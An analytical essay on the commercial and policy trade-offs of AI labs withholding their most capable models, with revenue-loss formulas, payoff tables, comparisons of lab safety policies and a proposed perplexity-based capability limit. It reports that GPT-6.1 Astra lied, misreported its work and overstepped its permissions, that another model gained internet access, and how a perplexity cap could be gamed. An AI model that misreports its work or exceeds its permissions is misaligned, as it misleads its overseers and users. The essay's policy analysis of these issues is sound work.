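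The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI warned users that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI knew what it had to finish before it could sell Astra. But a lab that keeps a model in a highly secure facility to prevent theft can't know when it will be able to sell the model until somebody works out how to serve millions of customers from such a facility.

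### What customers could buy meanwhile

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that when OpenAI cancelled the model, it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had launched the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers on November 5, and it also sold a mid-priced GPT-6.1 Sol that autumn. The shared version number is only weak evidence that OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Sol from the shelved Astra. If it did, it was already doing much of what a sealed lab would do.

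Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 in October and also released its stronger Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 that autumn. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall in late October. By November 17, it ranked Fable 5.2 first and the new GPT-6.2 Astra second. OpenAI's previous flagship was therefore no longer the best model on the market for part of the time before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it.

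The October figures from Ramp show no loss, since spending on OpenAI's tokens grew slightly faster than spending on Anthropic's. But they can't show what GPT-6.1 Astra would have added, and a customer who decided in October to leave might still have been paying OpenAI in November.

### Why a few weeks cost so little

Zhang and colleagues' estimates from OpenRouter suggest how the cost grows with time. If a year's progress multiplies a model's share by about 15, a product that is *t* years behind where it could have been would get this fraction of the share it would otherwise have had, at the same price:

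share kept = 15^(−*t*)

The share is about 80% for a product one month behind, about half at three months, and 7% at a year. These figures apply once customers have finished adjusting, and even on OpenRouter they had made only about two-thirds of the adjustment after two months. Most of the companies in VentureBeat's survey that had replaced a model needed weeks of engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra could easily have gone on sale before a firm that began moving from OpenAI to Google on October 1 had finished.

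Under this formula, a lab loses little by withholding a particular model forever if it soon sells something as good. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a sealed lab whose derivative models were always two months behind its best would consistently lose about 36% of the share it could have had. It would lose more if the lag grew, for example because rivals improved their models faster than it could distil its own.

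OpenAI's lag may well grow. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Rivals that have to meet similar requirements would slow down too. If rivals don't have to meet them, several short delays could add up to a gap large enough for customers to leave.

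Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company wouldn't have solved its problems, either. A model that misreports its work and oversteps its permissions is a hazard to the researchers who use it, and they may well give it more powerful tools than a customer would. OpenAI's November rules set separate controls for research, staff use and customer release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

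### What the written policies allow

Most leading labs have published policies that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists commitments to halt development among the policies' shared features. Several labs have also stated what they might do if a competitor took fewer precautions.

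#### OpenAI

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes a company blog post as saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

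The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusal to help them prevents less harm than before. This argument is sensible, but how well it applies depends on the type of danger. It would hardly have applied to the risk of GPT-6.1 Astra being dishonest with OpenAI's customers, because a rival's careless release would not have made the model more honest.

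Theft is closer to the hacking case, but only if the thief can get the rival's weights. If a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a foreign government gains little by stealing OpenAI's. If the competitor only sells access over the internet, the government still has reason to steal the weights from either lab.

The last condition offers less protection than it appears to. Suppose OpenAI guarded its weights at SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, and a rival sold a similar model guarded at SL2. OpenAI could drop to SL3 and still be more protective than its rival, but it would no longer have anything like a sealed facility. It would have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and its own people would make that judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains the clause, an internal group of leaders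 recommends safeguards, and top management can accept or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions.

The same framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. It kept the older Preparedness Framework for its own practices, including those that go beyond the law. The clause matters mainly for these voluntary practices, because a company can't waive a legal duty by amending its own policy. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it still used the existing version to clear GPT-6 Astra in September. The rewrite may change or remove the clause,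 and in practice OpenAI spent the autumn tightening its requirements while competitors' models were on sale.

#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay more protective than the rival.

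Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, TIME reported. It promised instead to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. If a rival's release meant that Anthropic no longer considered itself the leader, the promise to delay would stop applying without Anthropic having to relax it.

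Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer uses them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The passage does not require the company to announce a change or to remain safer than any other developer.

| Policy | After a rival's less careful release | Limits on relaxing |
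|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Permits weaker safeguards | Confirm the change, announce it, add no meaningful risk, stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Permits weaker safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, press for regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to delay lapses if Anthropic no longer leads | Match or exceed competitors' efforts |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Permits Google not to adopt some safeguards | None stated |

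No clause in the table requires a lab to relax its rules, so a lab could withhold its top model under any of them. But a chief executive under pressure from investors could also abandon a plan to withhold the model without breaking the company's rules.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A lab that can withhold a model on its own authority can also reverse that decision.

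### The proposal for agreed limits

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposed combining collective action by the labs with government measures to change their incentives and monitor them. OpenAI said elsewhere that it would start a voluntary effort on standards with other labs "with or without government support".

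Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the most specific proposal on November 30. They want labs to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise it in steps, taking each step only if safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, so they evidently don't want to end competition.

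An agreement like this could help a lab that wanted to withhold its best model. Each lab would have assurance that the others were also holding back, which Anthropic lacked when it held back Claude in 2022. Under a common limit, a lab would know roughly how good its competitors' products could become and could plan derivative models to match.

#### Measuring the limit

To set a limit, the labs need a number. OpenAI's suggestion, which came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (where *n* = *N*):

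perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × sum of log *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so the labs might agree that no lab would go below a certain figure until it had shown that its safeguards were ready. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it takes little compute to calculate and tends to improve steadily as models get larger and train on more data.

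Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that it would be easy to game and would push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

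Kaplan is right about the first problem, and two OpenAI models illustrate it. GPT-4.5, a very large chat model, almost certainly predicted ordinary text better than the small reasoning model o3-mini. Yet o3-mini easily beat it on competition mathematics, largely because of reinforcement learning. If labs agreed to cap only text prediction, they would have a strong incentive to focus on training that the cap didn't cover.

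A developer could easily game perplexity. Suppose a model has two candidates for each next token and always gives the correct one a probability of 0.8. Its perplexity is 1.25. If the developer flattens the probabilities so that the correct token gets 0.67, perplexity rises to 1.5, which makes the model look weaker. But the model still gives the same token the highest probability every time, so a user would notice no difference in an application that always picks the most likely token.

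An inspector with access to the model could catch that trick, and labs could supplement perplexity with tests of coding, research and hacking. A mixed measure would be harder to game, but labs would find it harder to agree on because each would favor the tests on which its own models looked safely below the limit. A rough measure can still be useful if the labs only need to spot large breaches. Kaplan's offer to collaborate suggests that the two companies disagree more about which measure to use than about whether to use one.

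#### Enforcing it

OpenAI's proposal is about how capable models become, including those used only inside a lab. These internal models are much harder to check than models on general sale, which any competitor can buy access to and test within hours. Inspectors would need access to training records and unreleased models, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets.

A limit on what labs sell might be enough if the only goal were to relieve commercial pressure. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept their public models below the same capability level, none would lose customers to the others by withholding a stronger model. But the withheld models could keep improving without limit, which Altman and Brockman want to prevent. Customers would also get worse products than the labs could supply, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to that.

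The labs would then have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard before they raised the limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that labs should have to write a structured argument for safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It concedes that such arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. A lab eager to move up a step could therefore submit a weak argument and claim to have followed the rules, unless someone outside the lab had the power to reject it.

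#### Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone

Anthropic says it will accept part of this. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's stock-market filing that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He says that in the filing, Anthropic presents AI that helps build better AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

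Companies write such filings for investors, and a promise to fall behind would alarm them. Mowshowitz thinks this one understates how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. Anthropic did keep Mythos Preview off general sale for nine weeks, but briefly holding back a finished product is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing the research that leads to the next one. OpenAI's delays in 2026 were also short. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* concedes that commercial and national competition create incentives that are hard to escape.

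Neither company can bring in every competitor alone. DeepSeek or Moonshot could stay outside an agreement without doing much damage as long as their models stayed below its limit. Members would want permission to respond if one of them released a stronger model, and would probably insist on it before signing. The agreement would then need its own clause about rivals, with someone other than the labs deciding when it applied.

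## A worked estimate of what withholding the best model would cost

A lab deciding whether to withhold its best model, alone or under an agreement, needs to estimate how much revenue it would lose. In summer 2026, withholding Fable would have cost Anthropic roughly $4 billion to $9 billion a year, out of $65 billion in revenue, if every customer of its other models had stayed. If Anthropic had also lost a tenth of the spending on those other models, the total cost would have been $9 billion to $14 billion a year.

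These figures depend on how much Fable's buyers would have spent on Opus instead and, more importantly, on how much other business Anthropic would have lost by no longer selling the best model. Nobody has measured either quantity well.

### Selling versions of different quality

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) sets out the standard theory of a seller who offers several versions of a product. The seller knows that some buyers care more about quality than others but can't tell which are which, so it posts a price for each version and lets buyers choose.

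Suppose a lab's second model has a quality of 8 and its top model has 10. Ordinary buyers value each point at $1 and keen buyers value it at $3. The lab can charge ordinary buyers $8 for the second model. Keen buyers value the top model at $30, but the lab can't charge them that much. They could buy the second model, worth $24 to them, for $8 and come out $16 ahead. The top model has to leave them at least as well off, so the lab can charge at most $14 for it.

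The top model therefore adds only $6 per keen buyer, because they would otherwise pay $8 for the second model. If the lab withdraws the top model, it keeps $8 of every $14, or 57%.

The cheaper second model also limits what the lab can charge for its top model, so the lab has a reason to make the second model worse. Lowering the second model's quality from 8 to 7 loses the lab $1 per ordinary buyer but lets it raise the top model's price by $2, to $16. This increases profit if there is more than one keen buyer for every two ordinary ones. A lab that keeps its top model off the market has no such reason, and should make its derivative models as good as it safely can.

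Mussa and Rosen assumed that each unit of a better version costs more to produce. Dall’Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, studied products like software, where the seller pays to develop the best version and can then make weaker ones at no extra cost. Derivative models fall in between, because distilling and running them still takes chips. In Dall’Ara and Sartori's model, all the extra revenue from improving the best version comes from the people who buy that version. A lab that never sells its best model would earn nothing from the last and most expensive stretch of training, unless that training also improved its derivative models or its own research.

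How quickly does demand rise with quality? Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, assume that each customer has a minimum quality, below which the model is useless to them and above which they will pay. A better model passes more customers' thresholds. The highest price a token could fetch is then proportional to

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

where *q* is quality and *γ* (gamma) sets how quickly the benefit of further improvement fades. At γ = −1 demand rises in a straight line with quality. At γ = 0 the formula becomes the logarithm of *q*, so each extra point of quality adds less than the one before.

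In this model, if running costs are negligible, the most a lab can earn is proportional to the square of f(q). A lab limited to selling a model of quality 8 instead of 10 would keep 82% of its revenue at γ = 0 and 60% at γ = −1. Hao and Merrill calculate that the recent growth in training budgets would maximize profit if γ were about −0.77, at which the lab would keep 66%. That value describes buyers only if labs are spending the profit-maximizing amount, which is doubtful.

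These percentages probably overstate the loss for a real lab, because Hao and Merrill's hypothetical firm sells one model to everybody, whereas most of Anthropic's customers had already chosen a cheaper model than Fable. But the hypothetical firm is also a monopoly, which makes the loss look smaller because its customers can't leave for a competitor.

### The formula

A simpler formula allows for both the customers who never bought the top model and the ones who might leave:

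loss = R·s·(1 − k) + R·(1 − s)·c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Annual revenue | $65 billion | Anthropic's annualised revenue, July 2026 |
| s | Top model's share of that revenue | 0.11 or 0.28 | Fable's spend share in Ramp's and Vantage's data |
| k | Part of the top model's revenue kept when its buyers move to the second model | 0.5 | Assumption |
| c | Part of all other revenue lost because the lab no longer leads | 0.1 | Assumption |

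The first term of the formula is the loss on the top model. At s = 0.11, Fable earns $7.15 billion and Anthropic loses half of that, about $3.6 billion. At s = 0.28, the loss is $9.1 billion. The second term is the loss on all the other models. At s = 0.11 and c = 0.1, it adds about $5.8 billion, for a total loss of $9.4 billion, or 14% of revenue.

This estimate uses the July revenue figure from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) because it matches the dates of the spend shares. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, put the run rate at about $81 billion on October 31, which would raise every dollar amount here by a quarter. But Anthropic calculates that number by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve months of subscriptions, so one strong month can move it a lot. Four times its third-quarter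 revenue is only $67.8 billion. By Ehsan's calculation, the October figure was also about 14% higher than September's, while Ramp's customers spent just 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens that month.

Using Fable's 33% share of Anthropic's spend in Vantage's data, instead of its 28% share of all spend, would raise the estimated loss on Fable from $9.1 billion to $10.7 billion. But even 28% is probably high for Anthropic as a whole.

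#### Choosing k

The value of k depends on how many of the top model's buyers stay with the lab, how much cheaper the second model is, and how much they use it:

k = (part who stay) × (price ratio) × (usage ratio)

Opus costs half as much as Fable. If every buyer stays and uses the same number of tokens, k is 0.5. If a fifth of them leave, k falls to 0.4.

A weaker model may need more tokens to finish the same job, which would raise k. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 cost 74% as much per task as Fable, so k would be 0.74 if customers kept doing the same tasks. On CursorBench, k would be 0.48. The price elasticities also suggest that people would use more tokens at half the price, although they weren't measured on customers being moved to a worse model.

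Vercel's figures from the suspension suggest a lower value, since few of Fable's buyers seem to have moved their spending to Opus. This would also fit Hao and Merrill's thresholds, because a customer whose work only Fable can do has no reason to buy Opus for that work.

#### Choosing c

Someone who bought Opus in July could have had Fable and chose not to, so withholding Fable wouldn't have made their product any worse. But some companies use Opus for most of their work and Fable for the hardest jobs, and they might move everything to a rival that could do both. If these companies supply 40% of Anthropic's other revenue and a quarter of them leave, c is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if every customer stays but Anthropic has to cut its prices by 10% to keep them.

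Anthropic's share of spending on Ramp fell by about 4% between July and late October, as OpenAI released stronger models. This suggests a c of about 0.04 over three months, but Anthropic was selling its best model throughout, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Little in Anthropic's contracts would stop c from rising further. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many could cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, or two months of revenue at July's rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum spending, and a lab planning to withhold its top model would have good reason to offer similar discounts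 beforehand. Switching costs would slow the departure of customers without such deals.

### Varying the assumptions

The table gives the total annual loss in billions of dollars, with R at $65 billion. The k values of 0.25 and 0.75 are the December price ratios between the top two tiers at OpenAI and Google.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.11, k = 0.75 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
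| s = 0.11, k = 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
| s = 0.11, k = 0.25 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 |
| s = 0.28, k = 0.75 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| s = 0.28, k = 0.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 18.5 |
| s = 0.28, k = 0.25 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 23.0 |

The loss on other models is the larger part once c passes

c = s·(1 − k) / (1 − s)

With k at 0.5, a lab whose top model supplies 11% of revenue, like Anthropic in Ramp's data, would lose as much from a 6% drop in revenue from its other customers as from withholding Fable. If the top model supplies 28% of revenue, the equivalent drop is 19%. A lab in Anthropic's position should worry more about keeping its other customers than about the people who want its best model. If the top model brings in a quarter of revenue or more, its own buyers matter most unless the lab starts losing other customers quickly.

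### When two labs decide

The loss also depends on what competitors do. Take two labs that each earn $65 billion a year when both sell their top models, with s = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1. Assume that all the other revenue a lab loses by falling behind goes to its rival, and that neither falls behind if both withhold. Each cell gives Lab A's annual revenue and then Lab B's, in billions of dollars.

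| | B sells its top model | B withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| A sells its top model | 65.0 / 65.0 | 70.8 / 55.6 |
| A withholds it | 55.6 / 70.8 | 61.4 / 61.4 |

A earns $9.4 billion more by selling its best model than by withholding it, whether or not B sells its own. If both labs withhold, each gives up only $3.6 billion, because their customers can't get a better model elsewhere.

If only revenue mattered, neither lab would want to withhold its best model, even if both did. But suppose each lab also values keeping its own model safe from theft. If that value is below $3.6 billion a year, both are better off selling. If it is above $9.4 billion, each withholds regardless of what the other does. Between the two figures, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer that both withhold but does better by selling whatever the other does. An agreement like the one Altman and Brockman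 proposed would help most in this range, if someone could enforce it.

The calculation changes if withholding one model is useless while the other lab's equally good model is easy to steal. Neither lab would then withhold its model alone, however much it cared about theft. If safety were worth more than $9.4 billion to each lab, they would be in an assurance game, as Anthropic was with Claude in 2022. Each would withhold its model if it expected the other to do the same.

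### Staying affordable after a rival sells

One possible limit on the loss a lab could afford is the point where its profit reaches zero. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable donations, was $2.463 billion in the third quarter, or 14.5% of revenue. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.28 billion, so each dollar of lost sales would save about 15 cents in serving costs. At that rate, Anthropic could lose about 17% of its revenue before its adjusted profit reached zero.

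If *L* is the largest share of revenue a lab can afford to lose, withholding stays affordable while

c ≤ (L − s·(1 − k)) / (1 − s)

With L at 0.17 and k at 0.5, the limit on c is 13% if Fable supplies 11% of revenue and 4% if it supplies 28%. The limit is sensitive to the cost of serving customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) at about 44%, below the 85% that the filing's serving costs imply. At 44%, Anthropic could lose a third of its revenue before its profit was gone, and the 13% limit would rise to 31%.

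A lab can turn the limit into a length of time. Suppose its derivative models are *d* months behind its own top model, and its top model is *m* months ahead of the best rival product. While *m* is at least as large as *d*, the derivative models match or beat anything else on sale. Once the rival gets closer than that, the lab's products are *d* − *m* months behind. Zhang and colleagues' estimates from OpenRouter then suggest that

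c = 1 − 15^(−(d − m)/12)

For example, a lab with a three-month lead and derivative models two months behind its best has a c of zero. If a rival's launch cuts the lead to one month, the lab's products are one month behind the market leader, and c is 0.2. With s = 0.11, the lab's total loss rises from $3.6 billion to about $15 billion, or 23% of revenue, above the 17% limit.

Under this formula, the lab reaches its limit when its products are less than three weeks behind, which is probably too pessimistic. If a third of the lab's other revenue came from customers who switch as readily as OpenRouter's do, and the rest from customers who never switch, the lab would reach its limit at about two months behind.

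#### If the derivative model matches the rival's

The loss is much smaller if the derivative model is as good as the rival's flagship. Customers then have no better product to leave for, so c is close to zero. The top model's buyers also have less reason to trade down, and the lab can charge them close to a flagship price. If k rises to 0.9, the total loss is $0.7 billion at s = 0.11 and $1.8 billion at s = 0.28, which a lab could afford for years.

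A lab that withholds its best model would still give something up. If the derivative model it sells matches the rival's best, its own top model must be better, so the lab could take the lead and win customers by selling that model instead. In the two-lab example, being the sole leader is worth $5.8 billion a year.

Matching a rival could also start a price war. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, labs that can supply the same level of quality undercut each other until its price reaches zero. Real labs would stop cutting prices at the cost of running the model. So far they have stopped well above it, since Anthropic's first-half revenue was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. Fradkin's explanation is that customers prefer different models for different work, so a lab can charge more than its costs without having the most capable one. A derivative model that is especially good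 at coding, for example, would be safer from a price war than one that only equals the rival's average score.

### What the formula leaves out

Withholding a model frees the chips that were serving it. If Fable used chips in proportion to its revenue, its share of the first-half serving bill was about $0.5 billion, annualized, and Anthropic would need some of that capacity for the customers who moved to Opus. If chips are scarce and Fable uses twice as much chip time per token as Opus, the freed chips could earn back the whole $3.6 billion. Anthropic could instead use them for research. In the first half, it spent four times as much on computing for research as for customers. A lab can use its best model in its own research whether or not it sells it, so only the freed chips count as a gain from withholding.

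The formula also weights every dollar of revenue equally. If Fable costs more to run relative to its price than Opus does, losing a dollar of Fable sales reduces profit less than losing a dollar of Opus sales.

Withholding its best model could help or hurt a lab's reputation. A lab that drops in the public rankings may look as if it has fallen behind, though Mythos brought Anthropic a good deal of publicity while hardly anyone could use it. A theft of the weights would also hurt a lab's reputation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists Dario Amodei's personal reputation among its business risks.

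The effect on recruitment is similarly uncertain. Researchers might want to join the only place where they could work with the strongest model. But they might also dislike the restrictions of a guarded facility, or prefer to build something the public can use. Employees paid in shares would also lose money if the share price fell.

Investors could react more strongly than the lost revenue would justify. According to PitchBook, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation assumed that its revenue would reach $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, so a lab that looked likely to grow more slowly would lose value even if this year's sales held up. In November, the top of the price range for its planned share sale valued the company at about $1.02 trillion. If that value fell only in proportion to revenue, a 14% loss of revenue would reduce it by nearly $150 billion. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be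 huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Anthropic has also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and it must pay for much of this however little its customers use. A lower share price would make that money harder to raise.
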